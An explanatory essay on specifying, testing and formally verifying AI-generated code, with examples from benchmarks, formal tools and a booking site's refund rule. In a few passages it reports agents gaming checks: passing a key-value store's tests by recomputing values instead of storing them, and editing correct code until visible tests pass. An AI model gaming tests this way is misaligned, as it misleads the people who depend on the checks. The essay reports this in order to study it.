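That score makes the compiler look better than it is. Half of the 299 hidden tests were not new to it, because they came from the suite the developer had used. From the published figures, it must also have accepted at least 70 percent of the 61 invalid programs. The four refund tests have a similar gap. Customers cancel their own bookings in all of them, so a site that let strangers cancel other people's bookings would pass.

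### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that follows the specification. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real repositories, gives a model a description of a change and checks the result with hidden tests. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

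An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate review, in which five experienced engineers examined each task, found 249 broken. Most of the faults were of four types, shown here with examples from the booking site.

| Fault | What it might look like for refunds |
|---|---|
| The test is too strict | It requires a function called `issue_refund`, a name the description never gives. |
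| The description leaves something out | The test expects a confirmation email that nobody mentioned. |
| The test covers too little | It only tries cancellations a week ahead. |
| The description is misleading | It promises credit, but the test expects a card payment. |

A test that covers too little lets bad code pass, while the other faults mostly make good code fail. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests for some of those tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed or remembered details that the description left out.

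OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only that February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reported similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark. OpenAI examined the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working code. After the July audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well.

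Developers wrote the overly strict tests to check one particular change and had no reason to make them accept every other correct implementation. A team that reuses its old tests as acceptance tests for generated code may have the same problem. Its tests should check results that the specification mentions, such as the amount refunded, and not depend on names that the agent is free to choose.

A wrong test can do more damage when an agent can see it, because the agent may change correct code until the test passes. When a test conflicts with a sentence in the specification, either could be wrong, and the agent often can't tell which one the owner would keep. The option to stop and ask for help is therefore valuable outside artificial benchmarks too.

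### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Code can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work in response to review comments.

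Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark designed for this problem. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks for projects they maintain, and each developer spent over 40 hours on every task. The developers also set the criteria a change would have to meet for them to accept it. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score.

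Many of the criteria concern things the task description doesn't state. A maintainer expects a contributor to reuse existing code where possible, follow the project's conventions and write tests that could catch a real bug. Cognition also added criteria for "thoroughness", which cover conditions an agent should be able to infer. If the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, the agent should fix both. On the booking site, an agent might correct the refund rule on the web page but leave the old rule in the phone app, and a test of the web page would still pass.

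When Cognition released the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. No other model in Cognition's comparison with the previous version scored above 29 percent. The scores are weighted, so they don't give the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept.

Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications and struggle more with what users leave unsaid. The first claim looks too generous, given how often agents broke written constraints in ANCHOR. The second is plausible, but a FrontierCode score reflects both how well an agent works out what the maintainer wants and how well it builds it, and a fuller specification could directly help only with the former. Adding "Fix this bug everywhere it occurs" is easy, but writing down in advance everything a maintainer would object to is harder.

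### Turning written rules into automatic checks

Acceptance tests check what the program does. Rules about how the agent should work or how it should organise the code need other checks, and some of these can run while the agent is still working. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns the rules in a context file into such checks:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project.
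2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and decides what type of check it needs.
3. A coding agent writes the check, usually as a short Python program that developers can read and correct.
4. The checks run outside the model. If the agent breaks a rule, it receives an error that names the rule.

ContextCov blocks a forbidden command with a small program that intercepts the command and refuses to run it. It checks coding conventions by searching the structure of the code for forbidden patterns, and architectural rules by mapping which files use which others and looking for forbidden connections. A language model assesses rules that require judgment, such as whether one component is interfering with another's data, and its verdict produces only a warning.

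Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.2. A model had compiled the context files from each project's documentation and settings. Every agent received the rules as text. Some also received review comments from a second model, and others received errors from the automatic checks. Both groups had up to five rounds of correction.

| Feedback | Changes with no violation | Bugs fixed |
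|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The comparison favours ContextCov because the checks that helped the agent correct its work also decided whether it had complied, much like grading an agent on tests it could see. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and agreed with 83 percent, so about one report in six was false. This review doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

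The number of bugs fixed is better evidence, because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. Enforcing the rules didn't stop agents from solving problems, and it may have helped. The average task took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without feedback.

To write an automatic check, a model still has to interpret the rule, but it does so once, in code that a person can inspect, instead of again in every session. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it takes "Use pnpm" to forbid three competing tools throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Developers then have to make the rule more exact or add an exception.

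For the booking site, a check could stop any code outside the payments service from using the card company's software. Another could block the command that runs the full 40-minute test suite. The instruction to mark a refund as pending when the payments service doesn't respond is about behaviour, so it needs an acceptance test that simulates the failure.

### Existing code and tests as the specification

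In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) writes, "Compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide." Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and includes tools for building and testing it. In 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects some kinds of memory error that Zig's allows. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

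Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. He chose a mechanical translation that changed as little behaviour as possible, and the initial port took 11 days.

The old Zig program served as the specification. Its code defined what Bun should do in any odd case, including cases nobody had documented in English. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun itself used, so the same tests could check both versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor because it let agents automate much of the port.

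Sumner didn't expect the attempt to work. He changed his mind after a few days, when a high share of the tests passed and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the Zig. The resemblance matters as well as the tests, because a program built like SpecBench's lookup table could pass the tests but would look nothing like the original.

People still had plenty to do. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading outputs for problems, and when he found one, he had Claude change the automated process producing the code. After merging the port, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings.

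The port shows that agents can reproduce a very large program when working code and independent tests define what it should do. It is much weaker evidence that they could build one from prose. It also supports the earlier objection to Grove that finished code contains decisions that no prompt mentions. Someone porting the booking site to another language could use the old site in the same way, but the owner of a new site has no old program to copy. A faithful copy would also preserve the old site's mistakes.

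### Code that meets the specification but not the need

Krentsel and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test. It achieved this by recalculating each value when a test requested it instead of storing it, which was possible because the benchmark generated the values predictably.

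The written requirements didn't say that the store had to keep whatever values its users supplied. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of saying so. A stricter check of the code against those requirements would therefore not have solved the problem. They separate three ways in which accepted software can turn out to be wrong:

- **Evaluation gap.** The code breaks a written requirement and the checks miss it. The booking site pays a refund twice, but no test cancels twice.
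- **Requirement gap.** The written requirement differs from what people want. The site applies a 24-hour limit correctly, but the owner wanted the previous calendar date.
- **Model gap.** The conditions assumed during checking differ from real ones. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) The tests use a simulated card company that accepts every refund, but the real one refuses refunds to expired cards.

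The key-value store had both a requirement gap, because the document omitted a requirement, and a model gap, because the benchmark's values were too predictable. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other.

Better tests reduce the evaluation gap, and a proof can close it for a fixed set of requirements and assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally prove that the other two gaps are closed while people's wishes and the world keep changing. They allow exceptions for narrow problems. A circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so someone can state and check the right answer for each. Even then, the result covers only the arithmetic, not whether the circuit overheats.

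For most software, some of the evidence has to come from use. In one of their examples, an agent processes its first refund of more than a thousand dollars, and only then does the company realise that large refunds need human approval. They recommend releasing generated software to a few users first, monitoring it, and deciding in advance what would make the team withdraw it. When something goes wrong, the team should find out whether the code, the requirement, the assumptions or the tests were at fault, and fix that before regenerating the code.

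The owner of the booking site could try a new refund rule at one venue for a month and compare the refunds with the previous month's. If refunds to expired cards start failing, the owner has to decide where that money should go, add the decision to the specification, and make the simulated card company refuse expired cards too.

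## Replacing prose with formal specifications

A proof can cover every case that tests of the refund rule miss, but somebody first has to write the rule as a formal specification, in a mathematical language that a machine can check code against. That person can misread the owner's sentence just as a programmer can, and the proof won't reveal the mistake.

### The refund rule in formal terms

A formal specification of a function usually consists of a precondition, which must be true of the input before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true of the output afterwards. For the refund function, let *price* be the total the customer paid, and let *now* and *start* be the times of the cancellation and the booking in minutes, so that twenty-four hours is 1,440.

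The owner wants to refund the full price exactly when the customer cancels at least 24 hours before the start. The most literal translation is

refund = price if and only if start − now ≥ 1440.

This is already wrong. For late cancellations it rules out only a refund of exactly the full price, so the site could pay half the price, or double. If the booking was free, a late canceller would even have to receive something other than zero. A better version fixes the amount in both cases. Here it is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where `requires` marks a precondition, `ensures` marks a postcondition and `==>` means "if the first, then the second":

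```
method Refund(start: int, now: int, price: int)
  returns (refund: int)
  requires price >= 0
  ensures start - now >= 1440 ==> refund == price
  ensures start - now < 1440 ==> refund == 0
{
  if start - now >= 1440 { refund := price; }
  else { refund := 0; }
}
```

The verifier treats the three inputs as unknowns and follows each path through the code, rather than trying sample bookings. On the first path, start − now is at least 1440 and the refund equals the price, so the first postcondition holds and the second doesn't apply. On the other path, start − now is less than 1440, the second postcondition holds, and the first doesn't apply. These are the only paths, so the code satisfies the postconditions for every possible input. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, the first postcondition would fail when exactly 1,440 minutes remain, and Dafny would reject the program.

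The translated rule also settles what happens on the weekend when the clocks go back, which the owner was never asked about. Subtracting two moments gives the time that actually passes, so someone who is 24.5 hours early gets a refund even if the venue's clock shows a gap of only 23.5 hours.

Loops need more work, because a loop can run any number of times and the verifier can't follow every path. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. It moves digits one at a time from the end of `cur` to the end of `res`:

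| Passes completed | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

In every row, moving the remaining digits of `cur` to `res` would give 321. Each pass moves one digit and preserves this invariant, so when `cur` is 0 and no digits are left to move, `res` must be the answer. The same argument works for a number with any number of digits.

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, pass the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, often with the help of automated tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

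### A sound proof and a double refund

The refund function above can refund the same booking twice. Suppose a customer paid $105 for a room booked from 10:00 on Saturday, cancels at 09:00 on Friday, and clicks again at 09:05. Both requests come more than 24 hours ahead, so the function pays $105 each time and the customer receives $210. The code met its specification both times, and refusing the second payment would have violated it.

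The proof is sound, and the specification is wrong. It treats each request separately and leaves out the owner's second sentence, "Cancelling the same booking again pays nothing." To include it, the specification has to keep track of what the site has already paid. Let *paidBack* be the total refunded for this booking so far, and add the clause

paidBack + refund ≤ price.

The old code now fails verification, because the second request would bring the total to $210. But every other program fails too, because the first postcondition still requires refunding the full price on the second request, which the new clause prohibits. The owner also has to change the first postcondition so that an early cancellation refunds price − paidBack. The first request then refunds $105 and the second refunds nothing.

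The limit on refunds is now an invariant of the whole booking, meaning that paidBack never exceeds price. It holds when the customer books, because paidBack is 0. An early cancellation sets paidBack to price and a late one leaves it unchanged, so no series of cancellations can break the limit.

This argument assumes that the site handles one request at a time. If a double click reaches two servers at once, both may read paidBack as 0 and pay. To rule that out, someone has to specify how steps can overlap, and many teams use TLA+ for this. A TLA+ specification defines a system's possible starting states and the steps it can take. A program called a model checker then checks every state that a small version of the system can reach, looking for one that breaks an invariant.

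### Code and proofs from a given specification

Models have quickly become better at writing proofs when they are given the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12,504 formal specifications. They use "vericoding" to mean generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

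*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) is a harder test, with 1,006 problems from programming competitions. Even when given the specification and correct Rust code, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for only 13.8 percent of the problems. On a sample of 200 problems, it reached 48.5 percent after up to ten rounds of correcting its proofs using the verifier's error messages.

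By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for the whole benchmark. Their verifier, Rust-Prover, translates Rust code and its specification into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. For the digit-reversing function, Opus 5.5 found the invariant by itself and finished in about two minutes. In a second run, the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the theorems and Opus 5.5 proved the rest, which cut the recorded cost from $1,792 to $643.

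Opus 5.5 had advantages that GPT-5.5 lacked, including unlimited runs of Lean. But Lean doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task and up to ten attempts, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Those proofs were already public, so some may have been in its training data.

Agents have more trouble when they must also write the code, across a whole project. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents formal specifications for 43 multi-module projects and 90 minutes to write the code and the proofs. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on a few shared invariants that it never found. Opus 5.5 was not tested and would probably complete more.

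In three projects, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler and slower one. The new code was correct, and the specifications did not require it to be fast.

A high verification rate can also mean that there was little to verify. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier system that writes Dafny programs. On a set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish running.

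Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification. Even so, 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 15 percent failed on another. A model had written those specifications too, and the most likely explanation for the failures is that some specifications didn't match the problem.

### From English to a formal specification

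In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (June 2026) reported how well 30 models turned English descriptions into TLA+. They gave 25 models with downloadable weights the same 26 tasks under four prompts. The highest rate of valid syntax for any prompt was 26.6 percent. Another prompt, which led the model through the parts of a specification, produced valid syntax in 24.9 percent of attempts, and 8.6 percent also passed the model checker.

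No attempt under the other three prompts passed the model checker, but Bisharat and colleagues attribute over 97 percent of these failures to problems in their own set-up, such as missing modules, so the zeros don't measure the models' ability. They tested five commercial models with only one of those three prompts. GPT-5 did best, with valid syntax on all 26 tasks and seven passes.

The study's term for a pass, "semantic correctness", is too generous, because the model checker only looks for violations of the listed properties. A TLA+ specification with the wrong refund rule passes if the rule breaks none of them.

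Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to measure the meaning of specifications directly, using a method called COINS. A model had to prove that each specification accepted a large set of correct outputs, then look for wrong outputs that the specification also accepted. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed this test for 28 percent of 164 simple problems. However, the best prover could confirm only 30 percent of expert-written specifications on the correct outputs, so the 28 percent probably reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

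VeriContest avoids most of this problem by running the postconditions as programs. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable formal specification for 57 percent of the problems, and the next best model did so for 27 percent. GPT-5.5 also wrote correct code for 98 percent of the problems from the same English descriptions, so it evidently interpreted many descriptions correctly but couldn't formalize them.

These models are all older than Opus 5.5, which seems much more fluent. For Rust-Prover, agents running Opus 5.5 rewrote 239 Verus specifications in another notation, and tests and reviews found no errors. But the originals were already formal, so the agents didn't have to interpret English. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far their results apply to specifications written from scratch.

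Teams with existing software face another risk. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English requirement and a C program that failed to meet it, without disclosing the mismatch. With their reasoning modes off, the models wrote a specification that matched the requirement only about a quarter of the time. The true share may be higher, because the researchers' checks couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's longer specifications.

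In 33 cases, the faulty program passed verification against GPT-5.5's specification, and in 27 of those the specification had copied the program's bug. A team that asks a model to formalise its old refund code could end up verifying the code against a specification that contains the same bug.

### Checking the specification itself

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that validating specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user knows what the user meant. He suggests starting with examples. A specification should accept correct outputs, which Lahiri calls soundness, and reject wrong ones, which he calls completeness. Both can be checked before any code exists.

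One of his examples is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. A model's specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it strong. But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result. Testing whether the specification rejected slightly altered versions of the correct outputs exposed the problem.

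Xie and colleagues tested whether postconditions would reject wrong outputs from deliberately broken programs. They had a model write plausible but flawed versions of each solution, and used a tool to make further small changes to the code. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that had passed human review. For example, one function should return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 if the number is missing, but its postcondition allowed −9 and −8.

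For the refund function, an altered output of $0 or $210 for a single early cancellation would fail the first specification. But each request correctly returns $105, so the double refund would go unnoticed unless someone thought to test two cancellations in a row.

A tool can also show the author cases to judge. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which, much like ClarifyGPT, finds these cases by looking for disagreements between generated programs. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might show the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. If a tool showed the $210 result to the owner of the booking site, the owner could say at once that it is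 wrong.

Many owners can't read formulas, but a model can translate them back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model describe the formal specification without seeing the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat the requirement. A second model then compares the two English texts. For the first refund specification, the first model might write, "Every request made at least 24 hours ahead pays the full price." It is easy to see that this doesn't match the requirement "Cancelling the same booking again pays nothing".

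On a set of Dafny examples, claimcheck averaged 93 percent accuracy across matching and mismatched pairs, compared with 89 percent for a single model given the same hints. All 182 mismatched examples passed Dafny's verifier. In a related comparison, the advantage almost disappeared when the judging model was strong enough.

Asking a model to formalise a requirement many times and taking the most common answer can select the wrong one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, describe a problem on which eight of 30 attempts made the same mistake and only five were right. In their method, the model writes the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that the model can't use the same structure in both. The method accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

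On the harder of two benchmarks, the specifications accepted this way rejected 96 percent of buggy programs, compared with 78 percent for the best alternative. Both figures cover only specifications that accepted the correct outputs. The two versions can still agree on a specification that lacks a rule the author never wrote down.

Contradictions are easier to detect in a formal specification, because a machine can sometimes prove that no program could meet it. In Vero, Ye and colleagues let agents submit such proofs instead of a solution, and this exposed errors that the human reviewers had missed. The same check would have caught the conflict between the two refund clauses.

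### Will cheap proof make formal specification ordinary?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He notes that proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, which few companies would pay for. If a model can write the proof, the cost falls, and it doesn't matter that models make things up, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has made a similar case for verifying AI-written software.

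The VeriContest proofs support the claim about cost, at least for small programs. They cost a dollar or two per theorem, which is less than most companies pay for a few minutes of a programmer's time.

Lahiri objects that verification tools are of no use until somebody supplies a specification. Kleppmann largely agrees, and expects the difficulty to move to defining the right properties. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the evidence favours Lahiri's, because methods for producing proofs have improved much faster than methods for reliably telling whether a specification is right.

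Formal specifications aren't always much shorter than code. The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code and 26 lines of specification. The refund function's postconditions practically repeat its code, so someone who misunderstood the rule would probably make the same mistake in both. This example fits Gonzalez's claim that a sufficiently detailed specification is code.

It fits the limit on refunds less well. The clause paidBack ≤ price is one line long, and it should hold whether the owner allows refunds until 24 hours or eight hours before the booking. Even if a programmer got the refund policy completely wrong, code that satisfied the clause could not refund more than the customer paid. Short properties like this are probably the best place for most teams to start.

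### Software that suits formal specification

Formal specification works best when people can agree on exactly what counts as a correct result and the answer depends on little outside the program. Parsers are a good example, because published standards define the formats they read. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which models turn the English text of internet standards into a formal format description, and a conventional generator produces a verified parser from it. 3DGen has handled 20 standard network formats. Sorting, searching and ledgers also suit the method. One of Vero's example specifications requires a new bank account to have a balance of zero.

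Concurrent software has a lot to gain from formal specifications, since tests rarely hit the exact timing that causes a failure. Amazon has used TLA+ since 2011 to check the designs of major cloud services. But the recent successes with models provide little evidence about concurrent systems. Ye and colleagues left most of these systems out of Vero because they were hard to translate into Lean, and the VeriContest problems are self-contained functions.

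For programs at the other end, nobody can define correct behaviour precisely. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine learning pipeline, or for code that responds to events arriving at unpredictable times. Other examples are a page layout that customers find easy to use and any feature the owner is still trying out.

Most programs have some parts that are worth formalising, such as a booking site's refund calculation and its limit on total refunds, and others that aren't, such as the wording of the confirmation email. A proof also can't guarantee that the card company will deliver the money, because it doesn't cover the company's software.

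The owner can get some of the benefit without a proof. A programmer can turn the limit into a check that runs before every payment and blocks any refund that would take the total above the price. Two requests that arrive together may still get past the check unless the database handles them one at a time. Models can help write such checks. In one experiment Lahiri reports, postconditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

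## Changing the specification and regenerating the code

The owner of the booking site has so far had the program written only once, but most programs in use keep changing for years. An advocate interviewed in ShiftMag's *The Real Source of Truth Is No Longer Code* describes handling those changes by "maintaining specs instead of code, and regenerating the code from them". The owner would edit a sentence in the specification, discard the old code and have a model write the program again.

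Regenerating code from an edited specification works only if the new program behaves differently where the edit requires it and otherwise preserves the behavior the owner cares about. Monperrus's coding agent reimplemented itself from an unchanged specification, so the experiment did not test the effect of an edit.

### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much chance matters. If one token's score is higher than another's by *d*, the software picks it e^(*d*/*T*) times as often. For a difference of 1, that is 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times at 0.1. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

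Even at temperature zero, two runs can differ, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

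Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, used a model at temperature zero to judge converted database code. When they repeated the same items, the model's verdict changed on 16.2 percent of them. They don't trace the cause, but the result shows that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict each time.

Coding agents add more variation because each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one. One run may open the payments code first and copy its style, while another starts with the calendar code. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which repeated runs of the same agent diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

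In principle, engineers can remove all of this variation by fixing the random choices, making the chips add in the same order whatever the load, and replaying the same results from every tool. The same text then produces the same program, but a team that wants the same program can keep the old one. People regenerate code because they have edited the text or want to use a newer model, and fixing the random choices does not prevent unintended changes in either case.

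A compiler can also produce a very different binary after a one-word edit, since it may optimise the whole program again, but the rules of the language still determine what the unedited parts mean. A model has no such rules, and every token it writes can depend on the whole specification. Changing "24" to "48" in the refund rule could therefore change how the site handles a fully booked room.

The effect of an edit also depends on the deployment. Grynets and colleagues tested one configuration change on three deployments of a system that classifies what users want. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on the first, fell by 3.4 on the second and stayed the same on the third. An owner who tunes the wording of a specification for one model may therefore have to tune it again for the next.

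### How much regenerated programs vary

Programs with very different code can do the same thing, so the variation that matters is in behaviour. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 seven times on the same task in the same set-up. The programs had 10 to 17 files and 41 to 626 lines of CSS, the code that styles a web page. With Opus 4.7, the CSS varied only from 273 to 395 lines over six runs, but scores for how well the program worked still ranged from 39 to 42. At a higher effort setting, nearly every run scored 42. The temperature couldn't be lowered, because it is fixed at 1 when Opus 4.6 reasons at length and can't be changed from the default in Opus 4.7.

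The best evidence that different code can behave identically comes from hardware. *VeriLadder* (2026) had models rebuild circuit designs from refined English descriptions, then used a tool to verify that each rebuild was equivalent to the original. When one model rebuilt a design five times, the versions were often nearly identical. But rebuilds by two different models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, had a median similarity of only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though both matched the original's behaviour.

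The descriptions had about 15 sentences for 40 lines of code and almost never contained code. In one example, the original instruction required a particular kind of statement, and every rebuild used it. The refined description gave only the function to compute, and the models wrote a loop instead.

Spec-as-source is meant to work this way, but both models succeeded on only 1,012 of the 1,460 designs in the sample, or 69 percent. Each circuit was also a small, closed problem with an original to compare against. A new booking site has no original, and no tool can verify that two websites are equivalent in every respect.

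*AfterVibe* (2026) had an agent regenerate the code changes for 72 tasks, three times each. The researchers compared the versions in pairs, scoring how many short character sequences they shared. The average similarity was 0.89 when both versions passed the tests and 0.86 when both failed. An incomplete specification often led separate runs to the same wrong solution, much as agents in *Confident and Wrong* repeated their mistakes. So if three runs produced the same refund policy, that wouldn't show that the specification required it.

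Bug-fixing tests give an idea of how much success varies between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Jarmak reports that the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, or 11 to 30 tasks. Temperature did not account for all of this variation. By the study's calculation, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. If a team regenerates its software once with a new model and gets slightly better test results, the improvement may be due to chance.

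Overall scores can hide changes in behaviour. *EvoWeb* (2026) gave agents ten successive requests to change the same web application and repeated the whole test three times for some models. Across these repeats, the standard deviation of the average grade over 32 applications was about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, a very steady result. But two versions of a site that each pass 90 of 100 tests may fail different ones, so customers could notice as many as 20 differences. EvoWeb's agents also kept the existing code between requests. None of these experiments made the most important measurement for spec-as-source, which is to edit one sentence of a specification, regenerate the whole program and count the unwanted changes.

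### Implementation drift and spec decay

Suppose the booking site's specification includes "A customer's session expires after 30 minutes of inactivity", but customers stay logged in for 60 minutes. This can happen in two ways.

In the first case, the agent installs a login library whose default limit is 60 minutes and never changes it. This is implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the specification while implementing it. In the second case, the agent builds the 30-minute limit correctly. Months later, customers complain that they keep losing half-finished bookings, so a developer changes the code to 60 minutes and forgets to update the document. This is spec decay, in which the specification goes out of date because the code has changed.

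A test that waits 31 minutes and expects the customer to be logged out fails in both cases. It shows that the text and code disagree, but not which one is wrong. The owner should correct the code after implementation drift, but the text after spec decay, because regenerating the code from the old text would bring back the behaviour that customers complained about. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to remember what people decided or find a record of it.

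Piskala says that spec-as-source eliminates drift by design, since nobody edits the generated code by hand. This rule prevents spec decay if everyone follows it, even during urgent repairs. But implementation drift can still occur, because each time the model generates the program, it can implement a sentence of the spec incorrectly or leave it out. Text and code are "always aligned by construction", as Piskala puts it, only if the generator never makes such errors.

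Long sessions seem to make implementation drift worse. *Specification Drift and SLUMP* (2026), a blog post about an experiment with coding agents, compares giving an agent the whole specification at the start with revealing it gradually. When the specification was revealed gradually, Codex still built the right components (its score went from 3.245 to 3.242), but its score for connecting them properly fell from 0.289 to 0.148. Claude Code's connection score also fell by about half, and its component score fell by 10 percent. Passing tests was only weakly related to how faithfully the code followed the specification. Regenerating from one finished document should avoid this problem, which is a point in favour of spec-as-source.

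Specification decay depends more on people's habits. GEICO advises teams to change the specification first and let the code follow, and calls this the hardest discipline to sustain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that including implementation detail in specifications may help agents but makes the specifications prone to decay. Their participants said they compared specifications with code mainly when they finished a change, so these checks can't catch discrepancies that arise later.

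### When the refund limit changes

Suppose the owner changes the refund limit from 24 hours to 48. The site has two old tests, which cover cancellations made 2 hours and 72 hours before the booking.

| Customer cancels | 24-hour limit | 48-hour limit | Old test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours before | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| 36 hours before | Full refund | Nothing | No |
| 72 hours before | Full refund | Full refund | Yes |

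Both tests pass whether or not the agent updates the code. If it doesn't, the owner sees a correct specification and two passing tests, but the site still refunds customers who cancel 36 hours ahead.

More careful tests create a different problem. The test for a cancellation exactly 24 hours ahead expects a refund, so it fails when the code correctly applies the new limit and passes when the code is out of date. An agent that can see the test might put the old limit back. The tests therefore have to change with the text, and preferably before the code does:

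1. Work out which cases the edit should affect. Here they are cancellations at least 24 but less than 48 hours ahead.
2. Write tests for some of those cases, including exactly 24 hours and just under 48. Run them on the old code, where they should fail.
3. Correct or remove any old test that contradicts the new rule.
4. Generate the new code and run all the tests.
5. Run the old and new programs on many other cases and look for differences.

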